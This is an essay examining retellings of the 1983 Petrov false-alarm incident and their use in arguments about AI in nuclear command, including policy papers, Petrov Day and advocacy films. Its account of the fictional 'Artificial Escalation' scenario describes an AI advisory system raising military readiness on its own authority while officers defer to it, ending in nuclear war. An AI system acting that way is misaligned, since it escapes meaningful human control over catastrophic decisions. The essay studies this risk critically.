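Russian officials had made a very different argument about Petrov in January 2006, when a campaign group honoured him at the United Nations in New York. Russia's mission there denied in a statement that one man could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It argued that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on data from a single system, because a decision required confirmation from several sources, such as radars and intelligence reports. The mission had an interest in making Soviet command look safe, as Putin did in making machines look dangerous, but its account is much closer to Podvig's. If it is right, an algorithm in Petrov's place would have sent a false report to people who would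 have wanted more evidence before acting.

Putin called the limits on AI's use in security "a question of humanity's survival", according to *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield May Decide the Fate of Humanity, Putin Warned* (Life.ru, 2026). He argued that AI makes weapons more effective and conflicts more destructive, and called for an honest professional discussion between countries about how to keep warfare within humanitarian limits. RIA Novosti also reported that he said the world must work out rules for AI in good time.

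These reports of the speech contain no commitment about Russia's own nuclear forces. In them, Putin does not promise to keep AI out of early warning or offer to join the Lima statement or the three-power promise, although either step would have followed naturally from his example. Vesti noted in the same article that Russia is also using AI in its war in Ukraine, giving the example of drones trained to find unexploded munitions.

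Putin showed no restraint about nuclear weapons in the same session where he warned about machines. Asked about NATO exercises near Russia's borders, he replied that Russia did not intend to attack anyone. But if anyone directly attacked Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, the question of using all the weapons Russia has would arise "inevitably and immediately", Mishina (2026) reported in *A World at a Turning Point*. A rule that people must decide on nuclear use is compatible with that threat, since Putin would be the one deciding.

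## The episode in campaigns and policy writing

Putin told the Petrov story without making any commitment of his own. Campaigners and policy researchers usually tell it to call for a change, ranging from a rule about launch decisions to the abolition of nuclear weapons. Their accounts of the night also differ. In some, Petrov keeps the alert from his superiors, while in others he telephones them and tells them it is false.

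### Luck, heroes and abolition

On 26 September 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, honoured Petrov in New York with a $50,000 award. He had died the year before, so his daughter Elena collected it. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, presented the award. His write-up of the ceremony, *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (Tegmark, 2018), includes an account of the night that mostly matches the record. In this account, Petrov went against procedure and told his commanders that the alert was false "before he knew that to be true".

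On its award page, *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018), the Future of Life Institute credits Petrov with "overriding" the Soviet warning system. That word is too strong, because he contradicted the system but, by Podvig's account, probably could not stop its alarm.

The speakers at the ceremony took different lessons from the story. Beatrice Fihn was then leading the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on a treaty banning the weapons. She argued that nobody should have had to face Petrov's choice, that the world could not go on "relying on luck and heroes", and that governments should therefore eliminate nuclear weapons under the treaty. Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London, concluded that it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop as algorithms take over more decisions. Tegmark talked about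 diplomacy. Petrov's son Dmitry had missed his flight because the US embassy delayed his visa. Tegmark took the delay as a sign of how cold relations with Russia had become, which he thought made an accidental war more likely.

Fihn and Fry disagree about how far safety can depend on a person like Petrov. If most trained officers would have doubted a report of five missiles, keeping officers at their posts is a reasonable safeguard. If Petrov was unusual, as he believed, a rule that keeps a person in place does not guarantee someone like him. Podvig's view that many operators mistrusted the new system supports Fry, but only for that system in that year.

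Melissa Parke, who became ICAN's head in 2023, repeated Fihn's conclusion late that year in an article for the commentary site Project Syndicate. World leaders had just agreed several texts on AI safety, and she complained that none dealt properly with AI in nuclear weapons systems. She described the 1983 episode more starkly than it was described at the ceremony, writing that Petrov judged the alert false "rather than immediately alert his superiors" and that alerting them would "surely" have triggered nuclear retaliation.

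Parke then asked whether Petrov would have made the same call, or even had the chance to, if AI had been involved. She thought machine learning would reduce human control, because people cannot follow how these systems reach their conclusions and so struggle to notice a malfunction or tampering. She also expected it to leave less time to decide whether to strike, even if states used it only in sensors and targeting. And if AI made hidden weapons such as missile submarines easier to find, states might deploy their nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, before an enemy could destroy them.

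Parke does not think that leaving the final launch decision to a person would be enough. She quotes the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that people are "very poor" at supervising automated systems and intervening when they fail. She treats Petrov, who did that job well, as an exception that people should not count on. She supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons as a first step, but her main demand is that every government join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. She also wants nuclear-armed states to stop modernising their arsenals, even where they say the work makes the weapons safer.

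Most of Parke's case against AI would hold without the Petrov story. Petrov telephoned headquarters and was not the last barrier before a launch, so the record does not support the impression the story adds, that one man's silence was all that prevented a war.

### Keeping AI out of the launch decision

*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Brookings Institution, uses the episode to defend the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a much narrower goal than abolition. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has some stake in the statement because it and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing convened five years of unofficial US-Chinese talks that, according to the paper, laid the groundwork for it.

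One writer compares the 1983 alert with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983. In each case, the writer argues, a person was more cautious than the doctrine of the day, and an AI trained on that doctrine might have chosen war. In 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet positions in Cuba, and Kennedy refused. The writer concludes that the ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons.

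In this version, Petrov "single-handedly" chose not to recommend retaliation, at a time when doctrine probably required an immediate response to any attack. Both points are doubtful. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, not to recommend a response, and by Podvig's account the Soviet plan was to wait for nuclear explosions. The account is also inconsistent about what a machine would have done. Whether an AI would have reached Petrov's conclusion is at first "anyone's guess", but a few paragraphs later an AI-directed control centre, or a different officer, "would likely" have got it wrong. Only the first claim is defensible, because the answer depends entirely on how the AI was built.

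The Brookings article concedes that people will not always show restraint, that a very good AI might have recommended it in all three cases, and that AI could serve as a check on human thinking. It still holds that the launch decision is too important to trust to a machine.

Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, also wants to build on the Lima statement. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), she proposed extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or having each make its own declaration if a joint one proved too difficult. She also proposed talks in which these states would explain how they use AI in their nuclear systems.

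Messmer uses the 1983 alert as an example of a false positive, the statistical term for a false alert. She distinguishes software that follows fixed rules, whose decisions people can reproduce, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose decisions people often cannot explain. A false alert from a neural network would be harder to challenge, and there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train one on.

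The 1983 false alert was a failure of conventional software, not of a neural network. Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert only partly fit Messmer's argument. He knew the software's weaknesses, whereas an officer supervising a neural network might not know that system's weaknesses. But his main reason, the number of missiles, did not depend on knowing how the computer had produced the alert, so an officer could apply the same test to a system that nobody understood.

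Messmer is much more hopeful than Parke about AI in early warning. She thinks it could give leaders more time to decide by analysing sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people can, while Parke expects it to leave them less time. Neither has much evidence for her prediction. Parke cites a 2020 Princeton study, but by her own description it showed that leaders in a nuclear crisis are already rushed, not that AI would rush them further.

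### Lessons for the design of warning systems

The day after the New York ceremony, the Future of Life Institute released *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), a podcast about Petrov. Its host, Ariel Conn, said that Petrov told his commanders the alert was a false alarm, and that there would have been "a very good chance" of escalation to full-scale nuclear war if he had not. Her guests were Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

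Scharre explained the benefit of human judgement in the episode more exactly than most people who cite it. The computer had only satellite detections of flashes, which it interpreted as launches. Petrov could also draw on what he knew of the system and of how the Americans would fight. Scharre said a computer in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". He also drew attention to the flashing red screen, because the way a system presents a warning affects how a person judges it.

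Both guests resisted drawing a simple lesson about people and machines. Horowitz pointed out that organisations decide how to use technology, and that their choices differ. A state that fears losing its arsenal to a first strike has more reason to automate its response than one that is confident its arsenal would survive. He worried most that AI might speed up conventional war so much that a losing state would loosen its control over nuclear weapons.

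Scharre then argued that some automation of retaliation makes a false alert less dangerous, because it removes a reason to fire quickly. The campaigners leave this argument out. His example was the semi-automated Soviet reserve command post, which could order a launch if an attack killed the leadership. Many Americans were horrified when they learned of it. But in an ambiguous case like Petrov's, Scharre reasoned, the leaders could have switched it on and waited, confident that the Soviet Union would strike back even if they died.

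Conn and the institute also raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In its introduction to the podcast, the institute asked whether the next officer in Petrov's position would be more likely to believe a "smarter" machine.

In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Sara Nazir and Farwa Imtiaz, researchers trained in strategic studies and peace and conflict studies, support a proposal called "default-to-delay". Under it, a warning system that received anomalous data would slow the process down instead of speeding it up. They argue that Petrov did this by instinct and that engineers should now build it into the system. They wrote the paper for the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department centre, though nothing suggests that the department shares their view.

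Their account is confusing. They write that retaliation would have been "almost certain" and that Petrov "did not report", but then that he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. They presumably mean that he did not report an attack, but a reader could easily think he reported nothing. They also describe the lesson of the episode as consistent across four decades of arms control scholarship, which cannot be right, since the Soviet Union kept the alert secret until the early 1990s.

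Nazir and Imtiaz point out that Petrov could doubt the satellites because he understood how they worked, and Messmer's argument depends on this point. A senior official who reads that an attack is 94 per cent probable, according to a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, has no comparable basis for doubt. Nazir and Imtiaz also criticise the Lima statement for covering only the final decision.

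The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* tells Petrov's story while discussing a paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. In this version, Petrov telephones "False alarm" after the first warning and again after the fifth, and the officer who takes the call passes his message up the chain without asking for an explanation. This is one of the fullest accounts of what he told the command, although it too places him at the "precipice of nuclear war".

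Geist and Lohn were less concerned with computers misreading sensors than with computers becoming too good at finding missiles. If one state believed that another could find all its missiles, it might build more of them or plan to fire early, even if the other state's computers could not actually find them. Geist and Lohn wanted international dialogue and new safeguards, but some of the experts at their workshops hoped that a far more reliable AI might one day prevent mistakes that people make under pressure. The Petrov story has little to do with the danger of missiles being found. It is the reverse of what those experts hoped for, because a person prevented a machine's mistake.

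### Petrov Day

Some people observe Petrov Day every 26 September. The custom began on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users have long worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about those dangers since the early 2000s, proposed it in *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007), telling readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world".

Yudkowsky wrote that Petrov sent messages declaring the launch report false, and that Petrov's superiors would otherwise have decided whether to start a nuclear war. This account is more careful than many later versions because it leaves the decision with the superiors. But Yudkowsky also wrote that Soviet policy called for launch on warning, which Podvig disputes. He wrote that Petrov relied "solely" on the small number of missiles, but Petrov gave other reasons too.

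Since 2014 some people have held a small candlelit ceremony. James Babcock and several collaborators wrote its text, which LessWrong publishes as *Petrov Day*. Participants light candles for fire, language, writing and later inventions, and pile up papers on which they have written the names of their oldest relatives and surprising things they have learned. During the passage about Petrov, someone holds a lit candle close to the pile while everyone holds their breath. The reader then explains that Petrov reported a false alarm "instead of telling his superiors what the system was saying".

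Babcock and his collaborators do not propose a policy. They want to make catastrophic risks emotionally vivid to people who already believe in them, and they discuss nuclear weapons, then engineered viruses, then AI. They use the episode as an example of someone handling such a risk well, and claim only that a report of an attack "could have set off a nuclear war".

The ceremony includes a reason for doubting the alert that Petrov gave in one of his interviews and that most retellings omit. He said a missile attack would not start from a single base. All five supposed launches came from the same area, which was a second sign, besides their number, that something was wrong. The ceremony also includes his remark that he had imagined being responsible for a third world war and had decided that he would not be. But he told the Associated Press that he had had no time for such thoughts. His interviews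 therefore give some support to both views of his motive: that he was moved by a horror of nuclear war, as Nazir and Imtiaz believe, and that he was simply trying to work out whether a computer was reliable.

LessWrong has also marked Petrov Day since 2019 with a game in which users can take down its front page for 24 hours, according to the site's overview of the custom. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) reproduces the message that 270 chosen users received that year. Each got a personal code, so everyone would know who had used it.

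Users have argued for years about whether the game fits the story. Some objected that it rewards people for doing what the group expects, while Petrov went against what his role seemed to require. Others replied that the point is to avoid destroying something valuable for no reason. Another suggestion was that Petrov deserves credit for telling his superiors what he actually believed. This is only partly true, because he expressed more confidence than he had. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, but according to the newspaper Sun Journal, he told his superiors in a firm voice that there was no attack.

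*A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) adds the February expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Its compiler cut most of the excerpts from AI research papers so that friends with no interest in AI risk could take part.

### The retellings and the record

Two more versions depart from the record. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word "launch" on the screen as "an automatic order to prepare for retaliation". No other account of the bunker supports this, and the word referred to an American launch. In *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day*, a newsletter published the day before Petrov Day, Matey-Coste (2026) wrote that Petrov disobeyed orders and reported a computer glitch, so that Soviet leaders "were never faced with a warning". The table compares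 these versions with the record.

| Source | What Petrov did | What a report of an attack would have brought | Support in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Syndicate (Parke) | Judged the alert false and did not immediately alert his superiors | "Surely" retaliation | He judged it false, but he did telephone. Certain retaliation: no support |
| Tegmark | Told his commanders it was a false alarm | Possibly all-out war | Good on the call; the danger is disputed |
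| Future of Life Institute (podcast) | Reported a false alarm to his commanders | "A very good chance" of escalation | Good on the call; the odds are probably too high |
| Brookings | Chose not to recommend retaliation | Quite possibly a "retaliatory" strike | Weak: he had no such recommendation to make |
| Messmer | Did not report an attack | Inadvertent escalation | Literally true, but leaves out the call |
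| Nazir and Imtiaz | "Did not report", then reported a malfunction | "Almost certain" retaliation | Good on the malfunction; no support for near certainty |
| World Economic Forum | Telephoned "False alarm" twice | Possibly nuclear war | Good on the call; the danger is disputed |
| Yudkowsky | Sent messages calling the report false | A decision by his superiors, under a policy of launch on warning | Good on the call and the superiors; the policy is disputed |
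| LessWrong (ceremony) | Told his superiors it was a false alarm | "Could have" set off a nuclear war | Good on the call; the most cautious about the danger |
| Matey-Coste | Reported a computer glitch | Presumably a counterattack | Good on the call; nobody knows that leaders received no warning |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | Served in a bunker whose screen ordered preparations to retaliate | Not stated in the passage about the screen | None for the order |

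The version in which Petrov told nobody probably grew out of loose phrasing. In a press article held by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the reporter wrote that Petrov decided he "would not notify his superiors" of what seemed to him a false report. Petrov told the BBC that he only had to reach for the phone to his commanders but could not move. Quoted alone, that sounds as if he never called, but the same BBC article describes the call in which he reported a malfunction.

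According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* in Peace Magazine, the alert had already gone to General Staff headquarters automatically. If so, silence would not have kept it from the command. The Soviet officers' accounts conflict on whether this happened, so Matey-Coste cannot know that the leadership received no warning.

The retellings also differ on why Petrov was reprimanded. Messmer attributes the reprimand to "not following protocol", which suggests that the army punished him for his judgement. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, his superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork, as Petrov himself said. The reason affects the lesson of the episode, because punishing his judgement would have taught other officers to believe the computer.

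### The same demands without Petrov

Several of the most detailed policy texts on AI and nuclear weapons leave the episode out. One is *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), which the Future of Life Institute published that November, five years after it honoured Petrov. The paper asks the US government to prohibit or tightly restrict AI in the riskiest military decisions, require meaningful human control at every step of nuclear decision-making, renounce nuclear first strikes, and expand its crisis hotlines.

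One of their reasons describes a situation almost identical to Petrov's but predicts the opposite outcome. If an AI system reported that an enemy had launched a nuclear weapon, they wrote, studies suggest that people would be unlikely to oppose its conclusion, whether or not it was right. Their source for this kind of bias in other fields is a BBC News article, which is weak support for a claim so central to their argument. They ask for human control at every step because a person involved only at the end may simply accept the machine's conclusion.

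They also described "artificial escalation", which the institute had dramatised in a short film that July. In this scenario, rival states' AI systems respond to each other's moves faster than people can follow, and commanders defer to them for fear of falling behind. The 1983 alert would not have illustrated this well, because it involved one machine and a natural reflection.

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their closing statement, the Rome Declaration, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), does not mention Petrov, 1983 or any false alert. The participants called for a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems,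 and insisted that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. They also asked nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, move away from launch on warning and negotiate the elimination of their arsenals.

The participants argued from the pace of competition. They compared the AI race with the early nuclear arms race, which the world had failed to stop, and warned that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement in a crisis. They did not argue from a false alert, though one would obviously support longer decision times and giving up launch on warning.

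They did not define "reckless", so any government could call its own use of AI careful. In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Clarke (2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules. The network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes beginning with measures that do not need a treaty, such as hotlines, notice of missile launches and military contacts.

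An earlier laureates' declaration gave a reason that the Rome text lacks. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the signatories asked for human control because AI is fallible. Because people are also fallible, they asked that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 1983 story, about one officer's good judgement, supports the first request better than the second.

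James Muller, a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, spoke at the assembly. He reached the same conclusion as Fihn and Parke without using their example. Muller (2026), in *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*, argued that nobody can stop AI from merging with nuclear weapons systems, so the only solution is to abolish the weapons. He mentioned 1983 only for a letter in which American Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence as a temporary measure. His premise conflicts with the declaration the assembly adopted two days later, because a treaty against reckless integration can work only if governments can still prevent it.

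Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, spoke on the same day and did not mention Petrov either. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause. The person who approves a launch may have been misled at each earlier stage. AI might filter the data, present a confident but false picture of events, or give a president a short menu of targets. Under stress, leaders might trust its advice over their own judgement. Kimball also worried that a cyberattack on conventional command systems could look like an attack on nuclear forces if the two shared software.

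Kimball acknowledged that governments increasingly accept the principle. His notes to the speech cite two national reports for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions, so the Trump administration had kept the substance of Biden's 2022 commitment. Russia, which had joined none of the joint promises, reported that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Kimball complains that these governments have not discussed with each other how they put the principle into practice.

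His proposals therefore concern the systems around the person. States should keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and should not use AI to choose nuclear targets. They should build "firebreaks" into command systems to automatically block any step towards nuclear use that lacks human approval. They should also give up plans for prompt retaliation, and report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial that September, Kimball (2026) also called for independent audits.

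Kimball does not treat people as the reliable part of the system either. He said at the assembly that the world is already exposed to irrational behaviour by the few leaders who can order a nuclear strike alone.

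## Advocacy films and the 1983 story

*The Man Who Saved the World* (2014) shows one officer, Petrov, stopping a computer's error. In *Artificial Escalation* (2023), a short drama made for the Future of Life Institute, officers approve almost everything their computers propose, and a nuclear war follows. Campaigners have also used *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a Netflix thriller about a president with 18 minutes to respond to a single missile. Only the first film retells the 1983 alert, and the three do not support the same policy.

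### The Man Who Saved the World

The Danish director Peter Anthony wrote and directed the film. The Danish Film Institute's entry for *The Man Who Saved the World* lists Statement Film as the production company and records a subsidy from the institute. Anthony said in The Moscow Times' *The Man Who Saved the World* (2018) that the film could not be called only a feature film or only a documentary. The documentary half follows Petrov, by then lonely and bad-tempered, on his 2006 trip to the United Nations. In the acted half, Sergei Shnyryov plays him as he was in 1983, on a set that an architect designed with Petrov's advice.

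Petrov influenced both halves of the film, so it is not independent evidence about that night. CineVue's *Film Review* (2015) complained that the mixture of styles made it hard to tell whether the narration was reliable.

Several reviewers misunderstood Petrov's powers. According to The Village Voice's *We All Almost Died in a Nuclear Accident in 1983*, he had to decide whether to launch missiles in return. Ebiri (2015), in *Film Review*, thought that Petrov's confirmation alone would have set off a Soviet nuclear strike. The Moscow Times wrote that he refused to order a launch, though he had no power to order one. The reviewers may have picked up this mistake from newspaper accounts, but the film evidently did not correct it. The Associated Press story that The Times of Israel carried when the film opened in the United States was more accurate, since it left the decision to retaliate with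 the Soviet leadership.

The producers wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, and their case did not involve AI. Before the film's release, they arranged a day of screenings at more than 30 American colleges and universities. Stoelker, a writer for Fordham University's news site, attended one and quoted the producer Mark Romero, who wanted at least to "get rid of the chance of an accidental Armageddon". Romero thought almost everyone could agree on destroying old and insecure weapons. In *The Man Who Saved the World documentary review*, the critic MaryAnn drew a broader message from the film, that the threat of nuclear war will last as long as the weapons do.

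Empire's *The Man Who Saved The World Review* credits Petrov's "mistrust of a computer" with preventing disaster. This reading best supports keeping a human in the loop. Stoelker worried about nuclear weapons falling into less capable hands than Petrov's. That worry suggests choosing and training officers more carefully, which a rule requiring a human in the loop would not achieve.

No later film appears to have retold Petrov's story. *The Brink of War* (2026) is about the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, not the 1983 false alert (Levitt, *The True Story Behind The Brink of War*, 2026).

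### Artificial Escalation

The Future of Life Institute released *Artificial Escalation*, a film produced by Space Film & VFX, on 17 July 2023, the day before the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. In the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders discover that their new AI systems have sped everything up, leaving them little time to understand events, let alone stop them.

The Future of Life Institute also published a longer backstory, *Artificial Escalation*, with a timeline and source notes. In it, the US military buys TLDR, a fictional AI system that analyses data and advises commanders. Its developers train it on simulations until its advice closely matches that of human experts. China builds a similar system. Meanwhile, the United States gives Taiwan cruise missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and China abandons its no-first-use policy and adopts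 launch on warning.

At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on 26 October 2032, a malfunctioning Chinese drone strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwanese commanders pick one of the options TLDR offers and shoot the drone down. China responds by testing an AI cyberweapon, which enters the American nuclear command system through a fax machine in Nebraska. TLDR asks for a higher state of alert, and an operator agrees. TLDR then raises the readiness of American missile defences, which it may do without approval. The Chinese system's designers taught it that an American first strike would begin this way, so it starts moving missiles.

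TLDR next recommends DEFCON 2, the second-highest American alert level. Commanders accept the recommendation with little resistance, as if it were an order. Chinese officers, also following their system's advice, send autonomous underwater drones closer to American missile submarines. One submarine fires a decoy torpedo at a drone. The drone destroys itself to avoid capture, sinking the submarine with everyone aboard. By then, only 25 minutes have passed since the first drone went astray.

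The US President then approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads, and Taiwan fires 34 conventionally armed cruise missiles at the mainland. China concludes that an American first strike has begun. At 3:51 a.m. it starts launching 376 warheads, and the United States retaliates.

The notes cite dozens of sources, including congressional research reports, think-tank studies and news articles, but none about the 1983 alert. The closest link is the 2018 RAND paper by Geist and Lohn, which the World Economic Forum article discussed alongside Petrov's story. In that article, one of the two researchers warned that AI might convince people they would lose if they hesitated, making war more likely "even though the humans are still quote-unquote in control". The film makes a similar argument.

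The institute knew the story well, but Petrov had faced a single report that he could judge true or false. Nobody in the backstory receives a comparable report, because most of what the sensors detect is real. The drone did cross into Taiwanese airspace and the cruise missiles were in flight, but there are errors about what the other side intends.

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation* page, three of the institute's staff used a different precedent, comparing the danger to the 2010 "flash crash," when competing trading algorithms erased trillions of dollars from the stock market in under an hour.

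The notes are strongest on military programmes and doctrine. The American project to connect all the services' sensors and commanders in one network, for example, is real. The notes are weakest on the claim that officers accept the computer's advice, which matters most to the film's message. For this the institute cites general works on AI and nuclear stability. It describes only one study of people's judgements, which found that military strategists may be less forgiving of an adversary's AI errors than of its human errors. That is a different question from whether officers accept a computer's advice.

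AI is also only part of the cause of the fictional war. The institute itself calls two government decisions unwise: the refusal to allow inspections of Taiwan's missiles, and China's move to forces that can launch at very short notice. The governments also have no reliable way to communicate. If Beijing had kept its old policy, or had trusted a message that the missiles were conventional, the same computers might not have caused a nuclear war.

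Speed is only part of the explanation. The film's crisis lasts 93 minutes, and the President's advisers argue for about 25 minutes before the cyberattack, whereas Petrov had about ten minutes to decide. The machines do most of their damage earlier, when officers have to make many small decisions in quick succession.

### Why the two stories lead to different remedies

Scharre pointed out that Petrov could reject the alert because he could draw on knowledge the computer lacked. If future officers will be in his position, the obvious remedy is to keep them in that role, teach them how the system fails and give them enough time to doubt it.

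TLDR's operators are also in the loop, but they have no separate source of information and no particular reason to refuse any one request, such as a higher alert, which seems sensible after a cyberattack. A rule that a person must approve each step would have changed little, because people approved most of them. The funding ban in the 2023 bill would not obviously have applied either, because no AI in the timeline launches nuclear weapons or chooses their targets. The remedy has to come earlier, by keeping AI out of parts of the command system or by slowing the process down.

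The Future of Life Institute's page for the film calls on governments to agree on which uses of AI in nuclear command and control to prohibit. The institute's written recommendations of that November were more detailed. Max Tegmark told TIME that "nominal human involvement" does not mean that people keep meaningful control. In the Bulletin article, he and his colleagues argued that people could willingly hand functional control to AI "under the illusion that they still have it", and they considered this more realistic than a rogue AI.

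The two films can both be right because they assume different things about what the person in the loop knows and has time to do. Neither film can show which assumption fits a real command centre. Petrov's case shows that an officer can reject a computer's conclusion, while the fictional operators illustrate a prediction.

### A House of Dynamite

*A House of Dynamite*, directed by Kathryn Bigelow and written by Noah Oppenheim, follows American officials through the 18 minutes after sensors detect a single missile from somewhere in the Pacific. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, writes that the interceptors miss, nobody can establish who fired, and the head of Strategic Command urges the President to strike every potential nuclear enemy before they can attack. Viewers never learn what the President decides. Responsible Statecraft, which asked experts what they would have done, reported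 that Bigelow and Oppenheim left the decision out to start a conversation.

AI is a minor part of the film. According to Just Security, officials guessing at who launched the missile consider, among other possibilities, an AI-related failure in a nuclear command system. Just Security thought it more realistic that American satellites would quickly identify the country responsible.

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency objected to the film's failed interception in a memo, which PBS asked Oppenheim about in an interview. The film gives the interceptors a 61 per cent success rate, slightly higher than the 57 per cent in Kimball's count of 12 successes in 21 tests since 1999.

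Campaigners drew a lesson about nuclear strategy from the film. Kimball called for longer decision times, better crisis communications, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and much smaller arsenals. He also argued that the President could safely wait, because American submarines at sea carry about 950 warheads that an enemy could not destroy. A contributor to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, concluded that "fallible humans cannot be trusted" with such power. This is almost the opposite of the usual lesson of Petrov's story. In 1983 a person corrected a machine, but in the film the sensors are apparently right about the missile and the people are overwhelmed. A reviewer for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy institute, wrote that the film showed the "extreme powerlessness" of even the most powerful people on earth.

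### The objection that no AI holds this position

In June 2026 Peter W. Singer, an American writer on defence technology, argued in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, that films and studies about AI starting a nuclear war distract from likelier dangers (Singer, 2026). He pointed out that no AI is in a position to decide on a launch or to have a leader blindly follow its advice, and predicted that none will be. The studies he criticised include simulations in which AI models choose nuclear war.

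Singer's main reason was political. He argued that leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so than elected ones. He cited *A House of Dynamite*, whose President regrets that his team spent more time on a Supreme Court nomination than on a nuclear strike. Singer reasoned that a president who would not let an AI choose a justice would not let it choose war either. He thought Biden and Xi could agree so easily on human control in Lima because neither would have considered the alternative.

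He also saw little military demand. Armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets quickly, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. This suggests low demand, but a secret project would not appear in published requests.

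Singer's political argument is convincing about launch orders but weaker against *Artificial Escalation*, where the decisive mistakes come from officers who agree to raise an alert or move a drone. A leader's pride in his own judgement does not protect against misleading information that others have already accepted. Singer also agrees with the institute more than his title suggests. He expects rival military AIs to first encounter each other directly in a live crisis, where he thinks miscalculation is "almost certain". Both note that there is no real data on nuclear war to train an AI on. The institute infers that such a system would fail if a government installed it, while Singer infers that no government will.

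They differ most on what to regulate. Singer would focus on hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors. He estimated that these weapons could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Limiting them would give a person in Petrov's position more time, whether or not the warning system used AI.

Campaigners had answered much of this before Singer wrote. The nuclear powers say that they do not use AI in their launch systems. In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, Waslekar (2025), who heads the international think tank Strategic Foresight Group, called this "true but misleading" because these countries use AI to detect threats and select targets. Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite* reports a middle position from Josh Keating, a journalist at Vox. He considered a superintelligent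 AI seizing nuclear weapons a theoretical concern for now, and worried more about leaders who do not understand the AI in their command systems.

Horowitz (2026) raised the further possibility in the Texas National Security Review that governments will become more cautious about using AI in early warning and strike systems if they recognise its risks. The films might contribute to that caution and so help make the danger they depict less likely.

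### Evidence of influence

Only one test has measured how any of these films affects opinion, and it used a two-minute trailer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, commissioned the test, in which 1,000 Americans watched the trailer for *A House of Dynamite* and another 1,000 watched something unrelated. Kimball reports that the trailer group was less likely to say that nuclear weapons keep people safe (44.9 per cent did) and more likely to want a world without them (75.6 per cent). He does not give the other group's figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. He also does not report whether the effect lasted or whether participants were asked about AI. His prediction that people who watch the whole film "will surely feel even more strongly" is a guess.

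Advocates often point to an older example, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. NTI's *Nukes on Screen*, which offers expert help to film-makers, credits Hollywood stories such as this one with changing President Reagan's mind and leading to an 80 per cent cut in the world's nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute appears to share this view of films. In 2023, according to StarTalk, it gave an award to Walter Parkes, a co-writer of the nuclear thriller *WarGames*. That year it also released a video called "How two films saved the world from nuclear war".

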